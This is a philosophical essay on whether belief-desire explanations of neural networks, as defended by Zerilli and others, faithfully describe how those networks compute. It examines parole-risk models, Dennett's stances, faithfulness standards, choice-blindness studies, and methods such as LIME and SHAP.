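# Do belief-desire explanations of deep networks describe how the networks compute their outputs?

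## What is a belief-desire explanation of a network, and what would make it faithful?

A belief-desire explanation accounts for what a person or system does by citing what it takes to be true and what it aims at. For example, John went to the shop because he wanted milk and believed the shop had some. People often explain one another's actions this way, and some researchers in explainable AI (the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable) explain artificial neural networks the same way. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such explanations describe anything that happens inside the network or only summarize its behavior.

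The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses the example of a network that sorts prisoners who are up for parole into high and low risk. The network comes from Turgut Ozkan's dissertation, *Predicting Recidivism Through Machine Learning* (2017), which compared several statistical methods on US records of prisoners released in 1994. It takes in 80 numbers about a prisoner, such as age, prior arrests and the seriousness of the offence. Suppose it puts someone in the high-risk group. One explanation gives only the arithmetic. The network passed the 80 numbers through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units, multiplying and adding, and the result was above the cut-off. The other explanation is that the network believes that serious offenders reoffend and that this prisoner is a serious offender, and aims to score accurately.

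Zerilli counts the facts about this prisoner and the generalisations the network picked up in training among the network's beliefs, and sketches the generalisations as rules ("if the offence is more serious than *m* and the prisoner is older than *b*, then high risk"). Zerilli concedes that the network's desire, to assign a risk score, is rather trivial.

Nobody doubts that a network computes its outputs by arithmetic. It is much harder to say what would make a belief-desire explanation of those outputs true, and doing so requires a rough understanding of how a network works.

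### Inside the network

A network of this kind is one long formula. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The units' outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer, and so on up to the final score. The weights are the same for every prisoner, but the activations vary. If Ozkan's network ends in a single output number, it has 1,364 weights (800 into the first layer, then 400, 160 and 4), plus a constant for each unit, while large language models have billions of weights.

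A training program, not an engineer, sets a network's weights. It repeatedly runs past cases through the network, compares each output with what happened, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Hanson (2022), in *Skynet is Alive and Well*, describes doing this for a US government forecasting competition, using records of roughly 26,000 people on parole in Georgia. Hanson chose the number of layers and units by trial and error, and the finished network predicted reoffending with 67.73% accuracy, but Hanson could not tell which variables had mattered. Debus-Sherrill and Sherrill (2021), another team in the competition, had the same trouble. They add in *Predicting Recidivism with Neural Network Models* that the results shift slightly with every retraining, even with the same set-up, so the same person could be classed as a likely reoffender after one run and an unlikely one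 after the next.

Someone who can read every weight in a deep network still cannot say why it produced a particular output. In a simple linear formula, the weights would tell them. If each prior arrest adds 0.3 to the score, it adds 0.3 for everybody. But suppose a unit in a network computes prior arrests minus a tenth of the prisoner's age, with negative results set to zero. For a 30-year-old with one arrest the sum is −2, so the unit gives 0, and a second arrest changes nothing. For a 30-year-old with five arrests it gives 2, and a sixth arrest raises that to 3. The weight on arrests is the same in both cases, but an extra arrest changes the output only for the second prisoner. When ten such units feed forty more, which feed four more, the effect of prior arrests has no single value that anyone could look up. Camburu (2020) writes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks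 are powerful because they stack a great many non-linear functions, and that nobody has a general method for turning such a stack into something a person can follow.

Zerilli accepts that a network is in one sense a "mathematical glass box", since anyone with enough patience can recompute any output by hand. But the recomputation doesn't explain what the parts are for. Zerilli calls this, in a sense, an opacity in principle. That looks too strong, because Zerilli's argument is that untangling the inputs is *practically* impossible, and methods can improve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful about the same problem. Researchers know every weight exactly and can alter any number in the computation, they write, yet do not understand the system, because it grew through training and no one designed it. The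 variables that matter are generally not single units or weights, and researchers have to discover them by experiment, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

A language model is a network used to take in text and produce more text. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network turns these lists, layer by layer, into a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a paragraph takes a hundred or more passes through the network.

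Here researchers can partly read the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had found the features using a more readable stand-in model, but the answer changed in the original model. The beliefs that Zerilli ascribes to the parole network are illustrations and have not been tested in this way.

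### Dennett's stances and Fodor's inner states

The idea that one may ascribe beliefs to a machine without first looking inside it goes back to Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). In his example, a person playing chess against a computer can try to guess its next move in three ways.

From the *physical stance*, one predicts the computer's move by starting with the machine's actual physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through its circuits. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it "a pointless and herculean labor". Still, one can foresee a breakdown, such as one caused by flood water in the computer, only from this stance.

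Taking the *design stance* means relying on what a system's parts are for and assuming that they work. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of using a toaster, where one puts the bread in the slots, presses the lever and waits. For the chess computer, the design stance means following the program's instructions. The arithmetic of the parole network is also a design-stance description, at a very low level of design.

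A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent. The player works out the best move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the computer has about the board, and predicts that the computer will make it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves in any other way. He calls the method precarious because it assumes that the program is well designed as well as unbroken, so it fails against a program that plays stupidly.

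Dennett thinks the worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs is misplaced. To call something an intentional system is only to claim that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions would be the same if we called them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can switch between them, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

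Jerry Fodor wanted more from belief-desire explanations than Dennett did. He was as impressed as Dennett by how well belief-desire talk predicts people. When a stranger phones from Arizona and Fodor agrees to lecture there, both of them turn up at the right airport days later. But Fodor held that a scientific psychology would vindicate such talk by finding real inner states that are about something, so that they can be true or false, and that cause behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives the example of John, whose belief about the milk is a state of John and helps to send him to the shop. (Fodor also thought that such states are built like sentences in an inner language, but one can reject that claim and keep the rest.) Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, replies that everyone already agreed that people cannot do without belief-desire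 talk in daily life, and that Fodor never gives an argument from there to real inner states.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with the story of a designer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level, amounts to a stored statement that the queen should come out early. On Dennett's account, ascribing the belief is still perfectly legitimate. Someone who sides with Fodor will ask which inner state is the belief and, if there isn't one, will treat the remark as a convenient summary of how the program plays.

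The same goes for "it believes that serious offenders reoffend". For Dennett, it is enough that people who ascribe the belief can predict the scores. For Fodor, the network must contain a state that has this meaning and helps produce the score, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Zerilli follows Dennett, arguing that whether the stance works matters more for judging a decision than why it works. Bridewell claims that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that people readily describe as wanting to win, has no inner structures that correspond to beliefs or desires. That may be true, but Bridewell offers no evidence for this claim about the network's internals.

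### Faithful, plausible, or just right about the outputs

Zerilli finds three aims in explainable AI. An explanation is *complete* if it lays out the system's whole inner structure and how it operates. It has *fidelity*, or realism, if it is faithful to the way the system computes its predictions. It is *interpretable* if the person affected by the decision can understand it, which often means that it uses the everyday vocabulary of agents and their reasons. A printout of Ozkan's 1,364 weights, with the rest of the formula, would be complete and faithful, but a prisoner could not understand it. The belief-desire explanation is interpretable and plainly incomplete, and whether it has fidelity is an open question. Incompleteness alone does not make it false, since "the prior arrests raised the score" can be true of the computation and still leave out nearly all of it.

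This section uses "faithful" rather than "fidelity", because many computer scientists use "fidelity" for how well a simple model imitates the outputs of a complex one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will produce convincing reasons for a network's outputs, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the network computed the outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a risk score together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Belief-desire explanations seem especially prone to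 being plausible but unfaithful, because people find them the most natural kind of explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could tell, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what the model relied on.

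An explanation can also get all the outputs right and still be unfaithful. Suppose one program squares a whole number by multiplying it by itself, and another does so by adding up that many odd numbers, starting from 1. Given 4, the second program computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The explanation "it multiplies the number by itself" predicts the second program's outputs perfectly but misdescribes its steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires that, for inputs of a given kind, the intermediate values the explanation implies at each layer are close to the model's actual activations. Much of the older work did not distinguish the two. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is false of the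 two squaring programs.

Zerilli gives a less clear-cut case. Suppose a parole model never receives a prisoner's race, but does receive criminal history and age, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores well. Zerilli grants that this explanation would be "in some measure misleading" about what determined the scores, but still thinks it valuable because it would identify a real pattern in who gets a high score.

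The stricter standard is hard to apply to beliefs and desires. "It believes that serious offenders reoffend" doesn't specify any layers or numerical values, so someone has to propose which activations correspond to the belief before anyone can compare the explanation with the network. We also shouldn't expect a perfect fit, because any explanation short enough to be useful omits information. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to measure *how* faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or for a given range of inputs.

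We can ask three questions about any belief-desire explanation of a network: whether it predicts the network's outputs, whether it matches how the network computes them, and whether it is good enough for its purpose. Answering one does not settle the others. We can test prediction by counting how often people who rely on the explanation forecast the output correctly, on new cases as well as old ones. Testing the match requires looking inside the network and preferably changing something there, as the researchers did with Texas and California. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on who wants it and what for. Dennett's chess player needs only the forecast, while an engineer who has to repair a network will usually need the match. It is harder to say what a prisoner who wants to contest a score needs. Zerilli thinks a brief explanation that predicts well will often do, even if it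 is not faithful.

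## Why do some researchers explain networks by beliefs and desires?

Zerilli defends belief-desire explanations by arguing that a machine that does a human job should fall under the norms that already govern that job. A program that scores prisoners for parole, for example, does part of the work of a parole board. People judge a board's decisions by the reasons its members give, without asking for scans of their brains. Those reasons are usually beliefs and aims, for example that the board believed the prisoner was remorseful and wanted to give him a chance. If explanations of this kind are good enough for the board's decisions, they should be good enough for the program's, unless something about the particular program calls for more.

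The argument covers only one use of an explanation, which is to judge whether a decision was justified.

### Marr's two types of theory

Zerilli adds that networks and brains are hard to understand in the same way. The idea comes from the computational psychologist David Marr, who distinguished two types of theory in 1977. A *Type 1* theory breaks a task down systematically, as when one explains what a cash register computes, by what steps, and which parts carry them out. A *Type 2* theory describes something that depends on many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", so any shorter account leaves out something that matters. Marr thought that if even a Type 2 theory is too complex for anyone to follow, people should give up hope of fully understanding the thing.

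Zerilli classifies both deep networks and human reasoning as Type 2 systems, meaning systems that have only a Type 2 theory. A network's Type 2 theory is the complete list of its weights and operations. If people and networks are both Type 2 systems, Zerilli sees little sense in demanding radically different kinds of explanation for them.

Researchers who built neural networks in the 1980s faced the same problem and settled for whatever helped. They got a network to work first and looked for principles afterwards, for instance by altering its parts to see what would happen or by grouping its activation patterns. Zerilli regards many of today's post hoc explanations as a continuation of this approach. The precedent only partly supports Zerilli, because altering parts and grouping activations are ways of looking inside a network, while many of the explanations Zerilli defends rely on inputs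 and outputs alone. A Type 2 system also need not remain Type 2, since the experiment with Texas and California suggests that researchers can pick out meaningful steps in at least some of what a network computes.

### Short enough to use, accurate enough to check

Zerilli also has an argument that doesn't depend on comparing machines with people. The belief-desire form forces an explanation to be brief, and a brief explanation lets the people affected by a decision understand the reasons for it. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. Someone could try to explain the ban by scanning every councillor's brain before the vote, but it would be much easier and much more useful to report that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so.

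A brief explanation is worthless if its reasons are made up, so Zerilli also asks that it predict the system's behaviour. Explaining a decision by certain factors implies that the same factors would lead to the same decision again, which anyone can test by using the explanation to predict new cases. Zerilli wants these predictions to be "significantly better than chance", including for inputs the system hasn't processed before, and at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons human officials give. Accurate prediction isn't enough by itself either, because a perfect copy of the parole network would predict every score without explaining any of them.

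Zerilli argues that someone who knows the field often needs only a brief, predictively accurate explanation to judge a decision. The explanation doesn't have to make the decision look good. Once people learn that a classifier took an animal for a wolf because there was snow in the picture, they can dismiss that reason as bad. The explanation may also misdescribe the system's internal states, as long as it reliably tracks what the system does.

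That last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest. Zerilli says that to know why a decision was made, we must know that the factors we cite were "in fact operative", and offers successful prediction as the check. But a factor can predict a decision well because it is correlated with the operative one. Zerilli also compares explaining to working backwards from what an agent does to the goals and circumstances that would make it sensible. This often gives more than one answer. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. More observations will often show which explanation is right, but they aren't guaranteed to.

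Zerilli also grants that explanations without beliefs or desires would do just as well if they were as brief and accurate. So this part of the argument supports short, predictive explanations in general. Preferring belief-desire explanations requires a further reason, such as evidence that people find them easier to use.

### Predicting a parole score

Zerilli lists three rules that the parole network might have learned, and calls them beliefs. By "belief", Zerilli means whatever plays the same role in predicting the network's behavior as a belief plays in predicting a person's. This use of the word is neither literal nor merely figurative.

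Under one rule, a prisoner is high risk if the offence is more serious than *m* and the prisoner is older than *b*, and low risk otherwise. Under another, a prisoner is high risk if a count of episodes, presumably of past offending, is above *n*. Under the last, well-behaved prisoners are low risk and all others are high risk. Zerilli sets *m* at 8, on a seriousness scale of 1 to 10, and *b* at 21, and asks about a well-behaved 18-year-old who has committed a first offence of category 7. He gives no value for *n*, but a first offender will fall below any sensible limit.

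| Rule | Aged 18, category 7, first offence, behaved well | Aged 30, category 9, first offence, behaved well |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness above 8 and age above 21 | Low risk (neither condition holds) | High risk (both hold) |
| Episodes above *n* | Low risk | Low risk |
| Behaved well | Low risk | Low risk |

All three rules put the 18-year-old in the low-risk group, which is Zerilli's answer. The rules conflict for the 30-year-old in the last column, who is not Zerilli's example. To predict this score we would have to know which rule wins, and Zerilli doesn't say. This is not a serious objection to the example, since Zerilli calls the rules very crude, but it shows that a fuller list of beliefs would have to include an order of priority. With 80 inputs, the rules and their order could run to many pages. Zerilli recognises that where many features matter about equally, a short list predicts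 badly and a full list is too long for a prisoner to use. Rules that fit one decision may also contradict the rules that fit others.

Zerilli is still optimistic that a few beliefs can predict much of a system's behavior, and cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) of a risk tool used in the United States. (As far as outsiders know, the tool isn't a neural network.) According to Zerilli, the tool uses 137 variables, but its output can be predicted from just two, age and number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid, however, reported that predictions based on those two variables were as accurate as the tool's in forecasting who would reoffend. Two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, so the result doesn't show that the tool's own scores are easy to predict.

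Knowing a few of a network's beliefs can be enough to support a complaint. If the network associated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing with a high risk of crime, Zerilli thinks the prisoner could challenge the legality of its risk score on that basis alone.

The network's desires are much less interesting. A chess program aims to win, and a thermostat aims to keep a room at 22 degrees and corrects for disturbances. The parole network only reproduces the kind of response it was trained on. Zerilli admits that saying it wants to do this amounts to saying that it wants to do what it does, but argues that even a trivial goal helps with prediction. Knowing which prisoners a parole officer thinks are likely to reoffend doesn't tell you what the officer will decide unless you also know that the officer wants to judge accurately. An officer with a secret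 tie to one of the prisoners might decide differently.

A parole officer's desire is worth mentioning in an explanation because the officer could have had a different one. Zerilli says it is always safe to assume that the parole network will act on its beliefs. Because the network's goal never varies, it can't explain why one prisoner's score differs from another's, so the explanation of a particular score consists almost entirely of beliefs. Desires should matter more for systems that act over many steps and might be pursuing any of several goals, such as a self-driving car.

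### People explain machines by their purposes

When people explain what somebody did on purpose, they mostly cite the person's reasons. The psychologist Bertram Malle puts the share at about three in four. The rest mention the background to the reasons or whatever made the action succeed. De Graaf and Malle recommended the same approach for machines in their 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) did much to spread the idea that explainable AI should learn from how people explain things to one another.

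Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied how people explain what a car does. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car marked in blue. In one of them, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians. Each of 54 participants watched seven animations and wrote four answers about each. Participants described what the car did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, explained how the surroundings influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

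Another 382 people then rated the answers, but not the plain descriptions. Each person rated 13 answers about one animation, for example on how satisfying and complete they were and how much they referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Answers about goals and answers about influences scored slightly higher than answers about what could have been different. The margins were almost the same, 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model, so asking for a purpose worked no better than asking for a cause. But whichever question the writer had answered, raters preferred answers that they thought mentioned the car's aims, and this predicted their ratings of quality and trust better than anything else the researchers measured. Even of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases of purpose such as "in order to" or "to let".

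It made no detectable difference whether the writer had been thinking of a self-driving car. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people do not hesitate to ascribe beliefs and desires to such a car. The test was limited, however, because only the writers were split into two groups, and the raters' questions all referred to a self-driving car. The low scores for "what could have been different" also call for caution, because those writers had to invent changes to the scene, and the raters then judged the result as an explanation of why the car had behaved as it did. In earlier research on a very simple program that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, people were more satisfied with explanations of the form "if the person had drunk less ...".

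There is decent evidence that people readily explain complicated machines by their purposes and like such explanations. This evidence can only be about plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the cars were animations and had no driving network whose computation an explanation could describe.

### Building an explanation from behaviour

If people want explanations in terms of aims, a designer can try to produce them automatically. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, do this for software agents without access to the agent's program. They watch the agent and describe each situation by a few facts a person can understand. They then count how often each action follows each situation, and which situation comes next. The result is a graph of situations linked by probabilities.

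A person next guesses what the agent might want. In this method, a desire is a set of situations and the action that would fulfil the desire in those situations. The researchers tried the method on agents that play the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, collect the soup with a dish and deliver it. The desire to serve soup consists of the situations in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, plus the action "interact", which hands the soup over.

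The agent's *intention* in a given situation is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire. To calculate it, the user of the method finds every path from that situation to one where the agent can fulfil the desire, multiplies each path's probability by the probability that the agent then takes the right action, and adds up the results. If an agent with soup goes straight to the counter 9 times out of 10, and once there hands the soup over 9 times out of 10, this path contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The user also picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and ascribes no intention when the total falls below it.

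Researchers can then use the graph to answer questions about an agent's behavior. When one agent stood with a dish at a pot of finished soup, the answer to "What do you intend to do?" was to serve soup, with an intention of 0.82. The answer to "How?" was to pick up the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. The answer to "Why this action?" was that it would probably raise the chance of serving soup.

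The method's success varied between kitchens. In one, it ascribed some intention to an agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled the intention in 91% of cases. In another, it could ascribe an intention to the agents that specialised in delivering soup only 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. In a third, a pair of agents had a respectable score, but the graph showed that one of them was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires the researchers had thought of. It was behaving at random while its partner did all the work. A user can learn this without knowing anything about the agent's internal computation.

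Less reassuringly, the method also ascribed intentions to an agent that the researchers had set to choose every action at random. In one kitchen, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, in situations where random moves were likely to end in the right action anyway, so the agent usually "fulfilled" these intentions. An intention in this sense is a forecast of how likely an outcome is, which can be high because the agent is pursuing the outcome or because the outcome is hard to avoid.

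Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, criticises the definition for mixing up how much an agent is working towards something with how feasible the thing is. Montese proposes comparing the agent's intention with the highest value that intention could reach if the agent chose every action for the sake of the desire. This should make it easier to spot an agent that could do something but doesn't try. The comparison would still use only the agent's behaviour, so a good result would show that the desire predicts that behaviour, but not whether anything inside the agent represents the desire.

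### Did anyone ever need to look inside people?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think it is a mistake to look inside a network to explain its outputs. In their main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through it. She understands no more than before. Cappelen and Dever point out that people explained and justified their own and each other's actions for thousands of years while knowing nothing about the brain's computational structure. They infer that explanation does not require such knowledge, and find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that the knowledge is also irrelevant.

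The history shows that people can explain each other without neuroscience, but it doesn't follow that they can explain networks equally well without looking inside. People who explain each other have similar bodies and upbringings and can ask follow-up questions, and Cappelen and Dever stress how little of this carries over to a network. They also describe a detector that seems to recognise stop signs but may respond to some obscure property that most of the training pictures of stop signs happened to share. We would hardly ever worry about that with a human colleague. One can check by testing the detector on unusual pictures, but examining its computation could help too.

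Cappelen and Dever's theory is meant to explain how the output "550" can mean that Lucie is a high risk, given the network's training and how people use it. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the network rated her a high risk.

### Are people as opaque as networks?

Nobody scans human officials' brains, but Zerilli's comparison with them also assumes that their stated reasons explain their decisions no better than a short explanation of a network explains its outputs. Zerilli and three colleagues had made this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which argues that regulators may be holding machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

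The best-known evidence comes from experiments on *choice blindness*. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many people failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, and that people were not just too polite to mention anything odd.

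Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports the same trick with jam and tea. After people chose a jam or tea, the experimenters secretly swapped the contents of the containers, then asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. They detected no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod, an aniseed drink.

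These people were sincere, but when they didn't notice the swap, they cannot have been accurately explaining why they chose that jam, because they had chosen the other one. So the fluency and confidence of an explanation are poor evidence that it is accurate. The trials don't show how often people give wrong reasons for choices they really made. A quick choice between jams is also not much like a parole decision, which a board may discuss at length and have to defend in writing.

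Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the comparison on different grounds. Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but argues that when they state a reason, they tend to commit themselves to it. A manager who says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience is under pressure to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way, and others will criticise her if she doesn't. Even if the reason played no part in the first decision, it can help produce later ones, an effect philosophers call *mindshaping*.

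Choice-blindness research offers some support. After experimenters switched people's choices of faces, those people tended to pick the face they had given reasons for when they saw the same faces again, rather than the one they had originally chosen. In another study, experimenters led people to believe that they had taken the opposite view on a political question. The resulting change of view could last at least a week, especially among people who had argued for the new view.

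Post hoc explanation systems don't change how a network computes its outputs, because a separate program produces the explanation. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation system that wrongly attributes the predictions to age because of a correlation in the records. The explanation will predict many of the scores correctly, but it will keep failing in the same cases until a person corrects it. A human official who gave age as the reason might start to base decisions on age. Peters doubts that designers would want to make the network follow its explanation, because they chose a complex network to get more accuracy than a simple rule would give.

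Mindshaping can make a stated reason a better guide to what a person will do next, but it can't make the reason true of a past decision, such as when a manager turned down an applicant for some other reason. Peters also argues that people must be fairly reliable about their reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This argument seems weak because people who overlook a switch between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam probably overlook many inconsistencies too.

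Still, Peters has found a gap in the parity argument. Zerilli requires explanations of networks to predict as accurately as explanations of people do, and sees no basis for thinking that they do worse. But if giving reasons makes people more predictable, explanations of people may be more accurate than Zerilli supposes. In 2022 Peters knew of no study that had compared the two kinds of explanation, so neither writer could cite a measurement. Peters also warns that people may trust a network's explanations too much when they take the form of reasons. People are used to reason-givers who try to live up to what they say, and may assume that the machine will do the same.

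### Where Zerilli asks for more

Zerilli doesn't think belief-desire explanations are always enough. If one fails to predict what the system does, it fails Zerilli's own test, and people need to look at how the system works. They also need to do this to repair a malfunction or improve performance. Zerilli also suggests that people should expect deeper explanations of simpler systems, because a very simple program may not do anything that deserves to be called a decision.

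Sometimes a system's reason for a recommendation is clear, but nobody can tell whether it is a good one. One program found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. The likely cause was that hospitals treated them more aggressively, and once doctors know this, they can judge the program's advice. For other odd correlations, nobody can find a cause. Zerilli points out that in those cases even a fairly rich explanation of the system may not settle whether its recommendation was justified, and thinks it would be rash to reject the finding just because it is surprising.

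Zerilli also assumes that people can take a network's "reasons" in good faith, because such systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". The claim is about supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new cases, and it is hard to dispute for the parole network. Zerilli relies on it to infer what a network will do from its beliefs alone. It is also one of two grounds for expecting network explanations to be at least as accurate as human ones; the other is that networks are probably no more complex than brains. Zerilli doesn't defend the assumption for systems that learn to pursue goals over many steps, or that write explanations of their own behaviour, so extending the argument to them would require establishing their good faith separately.

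## Do the standard explanation methods report what the network used?

Zerilli draws examples of network beliefs from ordinary post hoc explanation methods and has no special technique for identifying those beliefs. Zerilli reads these methods as attempts to write down what a network has learned. The best known, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, all indicate which parts of the input mattered to an output. If they are wrong about this, any belief attributed to the network on that basis will be wrong too.

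### Fitting a simple formula around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one output of any classifier without looking inside it. Suppose a network gives a photo a high probability of showing a wolf. LIME divides the photo into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with some patches greyed out at random. It runs every copy through the network and records the probability of "wolf". It then fits a formula that gives each patch a weight and predicts the network's output by adding up the weights of the visible patches. The fitting gives more importance to copies closer to the original photo. The formula can give nonzero weights to only a few patches, such as ten, and LIME shows the user the ones that counted most towards "wolf".

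In symbols, LIME's explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* of L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*)

*f* is the network and *g* is a candidate formula. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f*. It is the sum, over all the altered copies, of the squared difference between the two outputs multiplied by the copy's closeness to *x* (π_x). Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero for a formula within the limit on patches and to infinity for a longer one. "Argmin" means choosing the *g* that makes the total as small as possible. In practice the program only approximates this choice, because trying every set of patches would take too long.

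A surrogate model is a formula fitted to imitate a more complex model. Ribeiro and colleagues want theirs to be "locally faithful", meaning that its outputs match the network's for inputs near *x*. LIME doesn't examine the network's activations, so it can't show how the network got from the photo to "wolf". But it does experiment on the network, by changing the input and recording the output. If a patch has a large weight, hiding that patch should usually change the output.

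Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect directly. The classifiers sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words from each review, and LIME identified over 90% of those words. That is good evidence that LIME works for simple classifiers. For a deep network, there is no such list of words to check against, and some behaviour can't be explained by picking out parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain.

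SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the credit for an output among the network's inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the rule with a $20 taxi ride. If Alice orders the taxi, it costs $10, and Bob adds another $10 by joining. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaging what each person adds in the two cases gives fair shares of $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. Similarly, SHAP averages how much adding each input changes the expected output, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output. In a saliency map, each pixel's brightness or colour shows how much a tiny change to that pixel would change the network's score for,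 say, "wolf". Unlike LIME, the usual saliency methods calculate their maps from the network's weights.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) trained on the photos' activations in an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

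A very simple formula learned the snow rule, and the snow in its training data was not a coincidence. This makes the experiment more useful, because the researchers knew the right answer before they ran LIME. Later accounts get these details wrong. Zerilli calls the model a deep learning model, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the snow to a coincidence in the training data.

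Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background, as judged by a majority of three independent raters, rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

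Zerilli calls this "a very pure case of intentional explanation", in which the network believed that snow indicates a wolf and concluded that this snowy picture showed one. That belief is a general rule, so it goes well beyond LIME's output, which is a single photo with everything but a few patches greyed out. The 60 extra photos support a general rule, but not necessarily one about *snow*, since a light background at the bottom had the same effect. If the classifier also called a husky on white sand a wolf, "pale ground indicates a wolf" would be the better description. Zerilli's explanation also treats the answer as a conclusion drawn from a premise. The experiment gives no evidence for or against this, and a classifier that just adds up weighted activations has hardly any room for such a step.

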